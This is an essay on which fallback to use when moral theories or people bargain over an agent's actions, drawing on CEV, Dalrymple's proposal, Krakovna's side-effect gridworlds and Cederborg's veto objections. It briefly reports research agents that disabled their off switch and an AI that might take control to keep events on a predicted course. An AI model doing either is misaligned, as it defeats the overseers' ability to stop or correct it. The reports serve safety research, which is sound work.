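Giving each theory its own share, like the lottery, limits how much an improbable theory can require. Peter Singer holds that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier sketch of the approach, Plant (2022) suggests that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view would give away roughly 10%, or perhaps a bit more.

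The Nash formula doesn't always select an option, though. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved for a car but could use the money to save a child's life. Singer's view requires him to donate, while common-sense morality permits both options and ranks them equally. Common-sense morality therefore can't gain from any deal, so the product of the two theories' gains is always zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that George may donate either everything or only the share belonging to Singer's view. This rule keeps morality from being too demanding, but it gives up Pareto optimality, because donating everything is better on one theory and no worse on the other.

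### When separate spending cancels out

In Procreation, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to each, adding up to 1. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the utilitarian and anti-natalist values as

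u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, each theory spends its half on its favourite, because a given sum does more good there by its own lights than it would if spent on nets, whatever the other theory does. So f = c = ½ and m = 0, and both values are 0. The two initiatives cancel out, and Jane might as well have kept her money. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains over this fallback:

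(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = (3m)² − (10f − 10c)²

The product is largest when m = 1 and f = c = 0. Jane gives everything to malaria nets, which both theories value at 3.

The example shows why the owners need to be able to trade, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer separate shares to the other fallbacks. Doing nothing and an even lottery between the two initiatives are also worth 0 to both theories.

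If Jane has 80% credence in utilitarianism, separate spending is worth 6 to the utilitarian theory and −6 to the anti-natalist one. The utilitarian theory would therefore refuse to put everything into nets, which is worth only 3 to it. Plant suggests that when one party is much larger, it may reject the compromise and the parties will split the pot. But on these figures, moving equal amounts from fertility and contraception into nets benefits both theories, because those amounts were only cancelling each other out. The Nash solution puts about 56% into fertility and 44% into nets, which is worth roughly 6.9 to the utilitarian theory and −4.3 to the anti-natalist one.

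This calculation uses the Nash formula without exponents, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do. The credences therefore count only once, in the shares, which avoids the double counting that affects the lottery fallback. But without exponents, splitting a theory into copies changes the agreement. If Jane lists her utilitarianism as two identical theories with 40% credence each, the money for fertility rises from 56% to 60%.

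### When there is nothing to share out

Mining Safari is a case in which dividing the resources would be disastrous. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Partly blocking both washes debris into the water and kills them all, while blocking neither lets some animals in each shaft survive. The person deciding has equal credence in Singer's utilitarianism, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and a view of Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. Kaczmarek and colleagues assign these values:

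| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(In the story, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive if neither shaft is blocked, which should make the values 18 and 9. The argument works with either pair.)

If each theory gets half the bricks and uses them on its preferred shaft, every animal dies and the result is (0, 0). A lottery between the theories gives an expected ½ × (20, 5) + ½ × (10, 10) = (15, 7.5). Blocking neither shaft, which is also what happens if the person does nothing, gives (16, 8). Both theories prefer this to either of the other results, and it is the Nash solution whichever of the two is the fallback. The fallbacks therefore lead to the same choice here, but failing to agree is far worse under literal sharing than under the lottery.

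Kaczmarek and colleagues reject the literal division and treat the case as a choice between four indivisible options. For such choices, Moral Marketplace Theory uses the random-dictator fallback, so each theory gets a chance of being drawn to decide instead of a share of the bricks. Before the draw, the theories can make contracts about what the winner will do, and here they agree to block neither shaft.

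But Mining Safari isn't obviously an indivisible choice, since the bricks can be divided. The problem is that each theory's use of its bricks ruins the other's. In Torn Up, spending on one charity doesn't affect the other, and in Procreation each theory at least has a best way to spend its half whatever the other does. Neither is true in Mining Safari, where, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, Kagan's representative would not block shaft A if it expected Singer's to block shaft B. What each party would do separately therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, so the shares alone don't determine the fallback.

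In Trolley, contracts don't help either. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. Dangling his legs over the track would save one stranger, but it isn't a fair compromise because it would still violate his rights. Neither theory can gain from a deal, so the tickets leave a 10% chance that you push him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The alternative is Newberry and Ord's device of taking the most likely option instead of holding the draw, which here means leaving George alone, but the problems with that device carry over.

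Lloyd shows how the tickets relate to the shares. If a resource comes in indivisible units, a separate draw decides which theory gets each unit. With ten units, a theory with 60% credence gets between five and seven of them about two thirds of the time. With a thousand, it gets between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time. As the units get smaller, the result approaches the proportional split. A single draw for all the units would give everything to one theory.

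### Trading over a lifetime

Lloyd calls the underlying idea the Property Rights Theory and bases it on an analogy with how societies handle scarcity. A surgeon with unlimited organs for transplant wouldn't have to choose between a utilitarian reason to kill one patient to save five others and a duty not to kill. When resources are scarce, societies often assign property and let people trade, and Lloyd suggests treating moral theories the same way.

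This version replaces the Nash solution with a rule called Position Maximin, because some moral theories lack the von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities that the Nash solution requires. The rule considers the Pareto-optimal agreements that leave no party worse off than the fallback. It compares the lowest position each agreement has in any party's ranking, and picks the agreement whose lowest position is highest. If three parties rank three such agreements X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z, the rule picks Y, the only one that no party ranks last.

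Owners can also trade across time. In one example, two theories with equal credence each receive 50 units of money now and 50 later. The first has a much better use for money now, and the second for money later. If they spend separately, each gets a value of 750 on its own scale. If the first directs all the spending now and the second directs all of it later, each gets 1,100.

The analogy with property is less convincing when the future is uncertain. In another of Lloyd's cases, the two theories have 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving 100 more. According to theory 1, theory 2's plans for the later money are very harmful. So theory 1 spends its current 50 units on theory 2's favourite cause in return for control of about 25 of theory 2's 50 later units. The deal raises theory 1's expected value from 0 to about 36, and theory 2's from 100 to about 115.

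But Lloyd argues that the "dead hand" of past evidence shouldn't govern what a person does now. If the extra money arrives, the person should follow the deal that the theories would have made had they known it was coming. Under that deal, theory 2 gives up only about 5 units, so theory 1 loses most of the protection it had bargained for. On Lloyd's figures, the original deal's expected value for theory 1, allowing for the revision, is about −33, so theory 1 would have done better to refuse it and spend its own share. The revision prevents a theory from profiting from the person's earlier ignorance, but it also removes the guarantee that trade leaves every owner at least as well off as acting alone.

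### A protected place to walk away to

A share is useful as a fallback only if the other parties can't take it away. Critch makes this point about bargaining in general in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, a LessWrong post. Someone who makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation may be arrested instead of going home, so what happens outside the talks can depend on what happened in them. For the fallback to be constant, each party needs a safe place to retreat to, which makes it possible to "go home and do your own thing".

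Critch proposes deriving fallbacks from the boundaries that separate living systems from their surroundings, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. The first question is whether a physical barrier is strong enough for each party to retreat behind it with its resources. If not, a social convention may protect the boundary. If there is no such convention, the question is whether the parties would have agreed, behind a veil of ignorance about which party they would be, to respect the boundary. Critch presents this as a research idea and doesn't derive a bargaining solution from it.

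For two people with separate bank accounts, the first two tests may give a clear answer. Moral theories have no skin or territory, so only the hypothetical agreement seems to apply to them. As a commenter on the post points out, many existing boundaries are also arbitrary. A boundary around resources doesn't protect what a party achieves with them. In Procreation, each theory spends only its own half of the money but still undoes the other's work.

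### Should ownership be a premise?

Critics of the marketplace approach object that it assumes credences should act as property rights, when it should derive this. Credences clearly ought to affect the decision, but it isn't obvious that they should do so in this way. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credences are the exponents in the Nash formula, and the formula determines how the money is divided.

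Plant answers that it is fairly natural for someone with 80% confidence in a theory to give it 80% of their resources and see what happens from there, but much less natural to give it 80% of the "bargaining power". Plant also accepts that the best version of internal bargaining is an open question. Lloyd adds that this fallback follows from the market analogy, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose a fallback for its results.

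The critics can sometimes derive the proportional split. If both theories in Torn Up value money in proportion to the amount and the fallback is to spend nothing, the exponents in the bargaining formula give a 60/40 split. But if the deworming theory is cautious and values a fraction x of the fortune at √x, the same formula gives it only about 43%. Someone who is confident that Jane should still split her money 60/40 has a reason to start by assuming that each theory owns a share. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a credence should work like a property right.

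## The case for doing nothing

Under the inaction fallback, the agent does nothing if the parties can't agree, and each party gets whatever it would have had without the agent. Since a party can refuse any agreement that leaves it below its fallback, no bargain can make a party worse off, by its own standards, than if there were no agent. One could offer this guarantee even to people who never wanted the agent built. The lottery can't guarantee this, because a party may lose the draw and get something it regards as a disaster. Separate shares can't either, since in Mining Safari every animal dies when each theory uses its own bricks.

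An inaction fallback also stops a party from gaining from what it would do with the agent's power. When two parties shared ten units of money under the random-dictator fallback, party 2 got all ten because it might have imposed a project that was disastrous for party 1. Without that project, which nobody carries out, the lottery is worth 5 to each party and the agreement becomes (5, 5). With inaction as the fallback, the agreement is (5, 5) whether or not the project exists. This follows from Nash's condition that removing unchosen options leaves the agreement unchanged, which applies only while the fallback stays fixed. The lottery's value changes with the options, so the condition doesn't apply when they are removed. This difference matters most when some party would enjoy harming the others.

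If the agent does nothing, the parties still keep whatever leverage they have without it. A nation that could bomb its neighbour before anyone built a shared AI can still do so.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention doing nothing as one reasonably natural fallback for moral theories, alongside doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds, but they don't argue for either. The more developed proposals for doing nothing as a fallback concern an AI that would act for everybody.

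### Leaving alone what people disagree about

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, had more time to think and were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, in this sense he wants box B. The AI would predict what everyone alive would want under these conditions and act where their wishes agree strongly enough, or "cohere".

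Several passages describe when the AI should hold back. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, it should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If the predictions become too chaotic, a young AI "does not guess". It leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. If the programmers try a couple of reasonable ways of extrapolating and find no agreement, the system should "fail, because it looks like humankind doesn't want anything".

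A later wiki article, Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies the same idea to smaller disagreements. If people's wishes cohere on stopping a runaway AI from killing them but not on pizza toppings, the AI acting on those wishes should prevent the killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

This differs from an inaction fallback in bargaining because nobody has a veto. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. But a large enough majority can still override a minority, and he accepts that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The safeguard is an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it. Until the AI is irrevocably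 running, whoever holds the switch can stop it and leave humanity no worse off than before, so the promise that nobody loses by the AI's existence depends on that person.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the coherence rules before he finished the essay. If the first version of the AI needs broad agreement for everything, people may never agree on a better way of deciding, and they will be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. The rules might therefore belong in whatever system humanity chooses next, but the essay doesn't settle this.

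Sometimes doing nothing helps no one. In the later article, Yudkowsky imagines that two people ask for juice and you can carry only one kind. If they don't both like any one kind, you find one that one person likes and the other is "meh" about, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins. Neither person ends up worse off than with no juice, so the coin only decides who gains.

### A draw among improvements

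David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed a similar combination for much larger decisions. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple 2023) outlines a plan to confine a superintelligent system to a secure environment and take from it only plans for limited tasks, which people can check against formal safety requirements. A plan that changes the whole world should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements" for all citizens. To find one, Dalrymple would collect everyone's requirements and look for the Nash bargaining solution, with a random dictator as the fallback.

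In the comments, Thomas Cederborg objected that a few people who want heretics tortured could use their chance of being dictator to extract almost anything from everyone else. Dalrymple replied that the dictator, chosen by the draw, was only ever meant to choose among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Torturing heretics doesn't qualify, because it makes them worse off than they would be in that world.

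Dalrymple's hybrid fallback therefore has two layers, a lottery on top of inaction, and can give different results from inaction alone. In the earlier example with outcomes (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), Nash's rule picks (1, 1) if the fallback is inaction, worth (0, 0). Under the hybrid, the fallback is an even draw between dictators, worth (1.5, 0.5). This is already on the Pareto frontier, so the parties can't improve on it, and party 2 gets half of what it would get with inaction as the fallback. The hybrid removes the threat to push someone below the inaction level, but a dictator can still take nearly all the gains above that level.

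Dalrymple's post also uses inaction as a baseline for scoring plans. A plan would lose points for making the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. Dalrymple points out that this could backfire, since an AI can reduce divergence by taking control and forcing events to go as predicted. The proposed remedy is to make the AI's model deeply uncertain about what people will do, so that leaving them alone becomes the best way to limit divergence. One commenter asked how to define divergence, given that almost anything an AI does will have butterfly effects. The answer depends partly on what counts as doing nothing.

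### Stopping, never acting and never existing

Suppose an AI system has run a town's hospital for ten years, and the townspeople now disagree about what it should do next. "Doing nothing" could mean that the system stops today (a null act) and patients on ventilators die. It could mean that the system never acted after the town installed it, so the town noticed within a day or so and called the doctors back. Or it could mean that nobody ever built the system, so the doctors never left and the town spent the money on a bridge.

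The case for inaction rests on the guarantee that nobody is worse off because the agent exists. This guarantee requires the fallback to be a world in which the agent never existed. An agent that exists but never acts may still affect people, because it costs money and people make plans that rely on it. If the fallback is a null act, the guarantee is only that nobody will be worse off than if the agent stopped acting immediately.

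The version with the best guarantee is also the hardest to work out. The town would have to reconstruct how ten years would have gone if it had never bought the system, and it can't return to that history if the talks fail. The parties can judge agreements by comparing them with a world in which nobody built the agent, but somebody still has to decide what the existing agent does if they don't agree. This problem hardly arises before the agent is built, because the parties can simply not build it.

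For moral theories inside one person, "doing nothing" presumably only makes sense as a null act. Few people would want to make everyday decisions by asking how the world would have gone if they had never been born.

### Sushi, a vase and a winding road

Researchers have tested related definitions outside bargaining, in work on side effects. A robot that has to carry a box across a room should not smash a vase on the way, even if nobody thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error and receive, at each step,

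task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

where β sets how heavily side effects count. They compared three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

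The tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated environments made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
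|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Two of three distance measures make the agent remove the dish | The vase stays safe |
| Inaction | The person eats | In five of eight versions, the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The person eats | The vase stays safe |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent treats the sushi's disappearance as damage and stops it from being eaten. With the inaction baseline, the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoids it because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts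 it on a belt, the agent also has to predict what would happen if it took no further action.

Stepwise inaction did best overall when combined with a distance measure that reflected how much damage the agent had done, though one version of the plain inaction baseline did equally well. On another test, some agents with the inaction baseline disabled their off switch, but none with the starting-state baseline did.

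The vase result is weaker evidence about bargaining than it may seem. These agents lose reward for distance from the baseline, and under most of the measures that led to offsetting, a rescued vase counted as a change to undo. A party to a bargain objects only to changes it dislikes, so people who prefer an intact vase won't ask for a broken one. The sushi result applies better to bargaining, because a fallback that freezes the world as it was at the start would have the agent fight ordinary events that everyone expected, such as someone eating dinner.

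The problem with the stepwise baseline also carries over to bargaining. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. If the passengers are bargaining about where to go and the fallback is to do nothing, nearly any destination counts as an improvement. A passenger wearing a seat belt also has a stronger bargaining position than one without, because the crash would hurt them less, even though the seat belt has no bearing on where they ought to go.

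Following the road would be a better default, though it looks more like continuing the current policy than doing nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task. Alexander Turner and colleagues built on the first version of the Krakovna paper by measuring how well an agent could still pursue a range of other goals, and a revision of that paper tested their measure alongside its own. All of these experiments used one agent in a very simple world, with a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has such a model of a town, let alone of human history without superintelligence.

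### When doing nothing is what one party wants

Even where everyone knows what would happen without the agent, that outcome may suit one party much better than another. In the version of Trolley that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, two strangers will die unless you push George in front of the trolley. If the fallback is inaction, it is already the best outcome according to the theory that forbids pushing him. Any lottery with some chance of a push would be worse than the fallback according to that theory, so the only eligible agreement is to do nothing. This holds whatever the credences are, so someone with 99% credence in the theory that requires pushing would still leave George alone. The random-dictator fallback would give a 99% chance of pushing him.

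A fallback doesn't have to be anyone's favourite to have this effect. Suppose a person can spend their savings on a hospital overseas, which theory 1 recommends, or on a bigger house for their family, which theory 2 recommends. Each theory values the whole sum spent on its own cause at 1 and on the other's at 0. If the person does nothing, the money sits in the bank, and the family will inherit it eventually. This is worth 0 to theory 1 and 0.8 to theory 2. Let q be the fraction that goes to the hospital. For someone with 90% credence in theory 1, the weighted Nash solution maximises

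q^0.9 × (1 − q − 0.8)^0.1 = q^0.9 × (0.2 − q)^0.1

which is largest at q = 0.18. A theory with 90% of the person's credence gets 18% of the money. This is an instance of a result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove for any choice between two options. The credences divide only what remains once each theory has been given the value of its fallback, as far as the available options allow. Here theory 2 starts with 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to divide.

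This sometimes produces an attractive compromise. Kira, the diner with four moral views, could also skip dinner. Suppose each view considers an impermissible dish worse than no dinner. Then three views reject the pie, and Animal Welfare rejects the linguine. Only the curry is left, and Human Welfare prefers it to going hungry. Newberry and Ord expected her parliament to choose the curry, which the lottery has trouble producing. But Kira would get the curry even if her credence in Animal Welfare were 1% instead of 10%. With inaction as the fallback, a theory that mainly prohibits actions has a veto at any credence above zero, while a theory that mainly requires actions has to bargain for each one.

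A defender could reply that this is appropriate because causing harm is worse than allowing it. That claim is true according to many moral theories but false according to others, and a person who is unsure which theories are right can't use it to set the terms on which the theories bargain.

Among principals, those who need the agent least have the advantage. An agent that can cure diseases offers much more to someone who is dying than to someone rich and healthy, so the dying person concedes more.

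### Gregg and Jeff

Cederborg granted that Dalrymple's hybrid rules out the torture of heretics, but argued that it rules out everything else as well. Two people among billions are enough to cause this. Suppose Gregg and Jeff are both deeply committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone alive is a heretic according to at least one of them. If the AI makes anyone's life better than it would have been without superintelligence, Gregg or Jeff will see that as a change for the worse, and neither will accept anything in return. No option that improves even one life can therefore be a Pareto improvement.

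Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, makes the objection more general. In a large enough group of people, anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, will make things worse for someone. The set of permitted actions is then empty, and Cederborg concludes that the proposal is incoherent. In discussion, Cederborg gave the example of Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and that one that neglects this duty is evil. Bob would rather have no AI than let an evil one determine the fate of the world. He therefore considers even an AI that bakes one cake and then dismantles itself worse than the fallback.

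Bob can object to an idle AI if the fallback is a world in which nobody built the AI. But if the fallback is a world in which the AI exists and never acts, an idle AI is exactly as good as the fallback for everyone, so at least one option always remains. A commenter suggested switching to this second fallback, and Cederborg replied with a different Bob, who doesn't mind an AI that never acts but objects as soon as it does anything. This Bob can veto every improvement, but inaction is still an option, so the example supports only the weaker conclusion that the AI would be paralysed.

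Paralysis might be tolerable. Yudkowsky wrote that a project that finds no coherent wishes "must fail visibly and safely", and paralysis is roughly that. But he predicts in the same essay that if nobody builds a friendly AI, somebody will build an AI that kills everyone. If that happens while an AI does nothing out of respect for Gregg's and Jeff's vetoes, it will have failed almost everyone very badly.

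### Preferences about other people's lives

The objection needs very strong hostility, and a small model shows how strong. Let g, j and a be the improvements in the lives of Gregg, Jeff and a third person, Ann, compared with the fallback. Gregg thinks Jeff and Ann are heretics, Jeff thinks only Gregg is one, and Ann cares about nobody's life but her own. Gregg and Jeff each lose h units of utility for every unit by which a heretic's life improves. The three gains in utility are then

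Gregg: g − h(j + a)

Jeff: j − hg

Ann: a

If h is ½, an option that improves each life by 1 gives gains of 0, ½ and 1, so it is a Pareto improvement despite the hostility. If h is 2 and nobody's life gets worse, Gregg consents only if g is at least 2j, and Jeff consents only if j is at least 2g. Then g must be at least 4g, so g must be 0, and therefore j and a must be 0 too. The change comes at h = 1, when Gregg and Jeff start to care at least as much about keeping benefits from heretics as about getting benefits themselves.

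In the same model, when h is 2, Gregg and Jeff would both accept an option that makes each of their lives worse by 1, because each gains 2 from the other's misery. Ann's life doesn't change. If all preferences count, the option is a Pareto improvement, so a rule meant to protect people from harm would allow it.

Cederborg argues that some people have moral commitments they wouldn't trade away or lose on reflection, and that a single such holdout is enough, even if the average fanatic would compromise. Most real hostility may be below the threshold, since people who despise each other still trade, and it might lessen if they knew more and thought for longer, as Yudkowsky assumes in his extrapolation proposal. Nobody has measured how many people would refuse every offer, but in a population of billions, it would be rash to design a system on the assumption that there are none.

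The obvious remedy is to ignore preferences about other people's lives. If only g, j and a count, Gregg and Jeff can no longer object to Ann's good fortune. Cederborg notes that economists tacitly do something like this. An economist would still call a reform a Pareto improvement after learning that someone wants its beneficiaries to burn in hell.

Ignoring only the hostile preferences isn't enough, though. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which later fell into ruin too. Intef believes anyone with the power to do so must use the stones to restore the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty. Neither wishes anyone harm, and an AI could easily satisfy either demand, but not both. To remove their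 vetoes, we would have to disregard preferences about sacred places as well as about people, and presumably about forests, animals and works of art. The inaction guarantee would then cover only each person's own life, so an AI could flatten both temples without counting as making anyone worse off.

The remedy also removes kind preferences about other people's lives, such as a parent's wish for a child to flourish or an altruist's wish for strangers to do well. Moral theories would have almost nothing left to bargain with, because most of their preferences are about other people. They may need the remedy less, however, because it would be very surprising, as Cederborg points out, if someone gave credence to a theory that favours hurting another theory they also believe in. Still, two theories can block every option without malice if one forbids what the other requires.

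Another option is to keep all the preferences but count fewer people. Cederborg warns that this can be worse than paralysis. Suppose the improvements only have to satisfy Bob and Dave. Bob can now be persuaded to accept an AI if it punishes the half of humanity he considers heretics, and Dave is an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. Everything they could both accept makes the heretics much worse off and everyone else much better off. Cederborg would prefer to give each person a special say over any preferences the AI adopts about that person. This would protect Dave from Bob, but Cederborg calls the idea very underspecified, and it would not help Intef and Ahmose, because their dispute is about stones rather than people.

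Dalrymple originally asked only for something "as close as possible" to a Pareto improvement, which allows a plan that disappoints Gregg and Jeff. But then someone has to decide how much their disappointment counts against the gains of billions of other people. That requires a common unit of value, which the Nash formula was supposed to make unnecessary. It also weakens the guarantee from nobody being worse off to almost nobody being worse off.

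## The case for keeping the current state

With the status quo as the fallback, the parties can see what they would be giving up, because they compare each proposal with the world they live in. An inaction fallback requires them to imagine a world without the agent and compare proposals with that. Since every party has a veto, no change can leave a party worse off than it is now without its consent. However, a party that expects talks may try to alter the current state before the talks start.

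People have also planned around the current state. Suppose the couple's domestic robot cooks every evening, and one partner has accepted a job with late shifts because of this. The couple now disagree about what the robot should do at weekends. If it keeps to its routine until they agree, they are arguing only about weekends. If it does nothing, it also stops cooking on weekdays, which weakens the bargaining position of the partner who works late.

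Vetoes do less damage for the same reason. Gregg and Jeff, the two fanatics who disagree about who the heretics are, could block every improvement under either fallback. But if the fallback is the current state, an AI system that already runs a hospital would keep running it despite their vetoes.

### Wicksell's tax and the farmers' roads

The classic argument for giving everyone a veto comes from public finance. The economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that a parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only with nearly everyone's approval. If the spending is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of dividing the cost that leaves everyone better off.

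Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 80 to one district and 40 to another. If they split the cost equally, the second district loses 10 and votes against the bridge. If they pay 70 and 30, each gains 10, which is also the Nash solution with equal weights. If the bridge costs 130, no division of the cost will satisfy both districts, and the bridge isn't worth building. Wicksell settled for near-unanimity because a single member could hold out for a better deal under full unanimity. He also accepted that the argument holds only if the initial distribution of property is just.

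In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule people would choose for themselves, given two kinds of cost. External costs are what a person loses through other people's decisions, and they fall as more people have to agree, reaching zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree.

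In one of their examples, 100 farmers vote on repairs to local roads and pay for them through a common tax. A coalition of 51 can vote to repair only its own members' roads. Say each repair costs $100 and is worth $60 to the one farmer who uses the road. The 51 repairs cost $5,100, or $51 per farmer, so each coalition member gains $9 and each of the other 49 farmers loses $51. Under a unanimity rule, those 49 would veto the plan.

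Buchanan and Tullock argue that a sensible person would minimise the sum of the two costs, which for many everyday decisions means requiring fewer people to agree. They give unanimity a special place in choosing the rules themselves. Their argument therefore supports a status-quo fallback more strongly for two nations deciding how to govern a shared AI system than for the system's daily decisions. With moral theories, a person can calculate the Nash solution without any haggling, so decision costs are low and there is much less reason to settle for less than unanimity. But moral theories can't compensate each other in cash as the two districts can, so they have to find something else to trade.

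### Keeping things as they are can take work

Suppose a city spends $1 million a year keeping a road smooth, and its council can't agree on the next budget. If the fallback is inaction, the spending stops and the road breaks up. If the fallback is the status quo, the city could preserve the policy by spending another $1 million, which buys less asphalt each year as prices rise, or preserve the result by keeping the road smooth, whatever that costs.

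Countries differ in the same way. In the United States, federal agencies have to stop most non-essential work if Congress doesn't fund them. In Spain, the previous year's budget carries on until parliament passes a new one. Wicksell's rule for new spending is both an inaction fallback and a status-quo fallback, because the state isn't yet spending the money. The two fallbacks give different results when an existing programme comes up for renewal.

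Preserving a policy usually makes more sense than preserving a state. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, it lets the conveyor belt deliver the sushi and keeps the car on the winding road. The world can still change under a fixed policy, so the guarantee that nobody loses covers only losses caused by changing the policy.

### A committee orders pizza

A person can also be divided over whether to change course. In *Why Subagents?*, a post on LessWrong, John Wentworth models an agent of this kind as a committee whose members all have to agree to any change. Wentworth's example is a committee of two that is ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Their utilities, with the pepperoni member's first, could be:

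| Pizza | Utilities |
|---|---|
| Plain cheese | (0, 0) |
| Pepperoni | (1, 0) |
| Mushroom | (0, 1) |
| Both toppings | (1, 1) |

Each member approves a trade unless it lowers that member's utility. If the committee has plain cheese and someone offers pepperoni, it accepts, since the mushroom member loses nothing. If someone then offers to swap the pepperoni for mushroom, the pepperoni member vetoes it. Had the mushroom pizza come first, the committee would have accepted it and then refused pepperoni. So the pizza the committee ends up with depends on the one it starts with and the order of the offers. Whichever of these three pizzas it has, it will accept one with both toppings.

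Economists would say that the committee has incomplete preferences, because it neither prefers one topping to the other nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent committee would switch from pepperoni to mushroom for a free drink, but this one would switch only if the drink made up for losing the pepperoni.

A trader can exploit someone with inconsistent preferences by leading them through a series of swaps that ends where it began, taking a small fee each time. Wentworth's committee is safe from this. If it ended up with the pizza it started with and less money, both members would be worse off, assuming both care about money. But neither member ever approves a trade that lowers its own utility, so at least one of them would have vetoed a trade along the way.

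Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, if an agent with no preference between two options keeps the one it has. The number of members needed depends on the pattern of preferences, and the pizza example needs two. Financial markets are a real example. Traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so a market has no preference between one distribution of wealth and another. Its next actions depend on how earlier trades distributed the wealth.

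Wentworth hypothesizes that people are often like this too, with internal subagents negotiating over what to do. One commenter wondered whether a majority of subagents would be enough for many decisions. Another replied that unanimity is only an approximation that works if one ignores subagents too weak to block a given decision. But the mathematical result doesn't prove that the subagents exist. If any consistent pattern of switching and staying put can be described as the choices of a committee, then seeing such a pattern in someone is little evidence that they contain one.

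### When both parts would rather flip a coin

In the earlier example, a person can't decide between working on a thesis and sleeping, and scrolls through a phone until two in the morning. On the committee model, the sleepy part vetoes opening the laptop and the studious part vetoes going to bed. Suppose each part values its favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and the phone at 1. The committee is stuck with the phone, which gives each part 1, although nobody has exploited it. If it flipped a coin between the thesis and sleep, each part could expect 5.

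In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell use this kind of reasoning against the earlier post. They argue that a committee with vetoes would gain by agreeing beforehand to randomise. Once its members have made all the worthwhile agreements of this kind, the committee behaves like one agent with complete preferences. This fits Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums of utilities.

The argument is a problem for vetoing trades one at a time, but not for using the status quo as the fallback in the Nash formula, where lotteries are among the options. With the phone as the fallback and equal weights, the Nash solution is the coin flip, at (5, 5). The starting point then matters once, when the parties make their agreement, rather than at every later choice.

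But the parties also have to keep the agreement. If the coin comes up sleep, the studious part gets 0, less than the 1 it would get from the phone, so it has a reason to veto the result. To prevent this, it has to give up its veto before the flip. Two nations might manage this with a treaty and inspectors. It is less clear how one part of a person could bind itself to another, and if it can't, the phone may be the best they can get.

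Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need not choose a strategy that is worse than another available to it. Suppose an agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for a slightly damaged copy of A. If the agent can't compare B with either version of A, each swap seems acceptable, but together they leave it with something worse than it started with. Petersen's solution is for the agent to choose between whole plans. It discards any plan that is worse than another available one, and it doesn't later take up an option it has already ruled out. It may finish with A or B, but not with the damaged copy. Petersen proves that an agent following such a rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including in a broad range of cases where the outcomes are uncertain.

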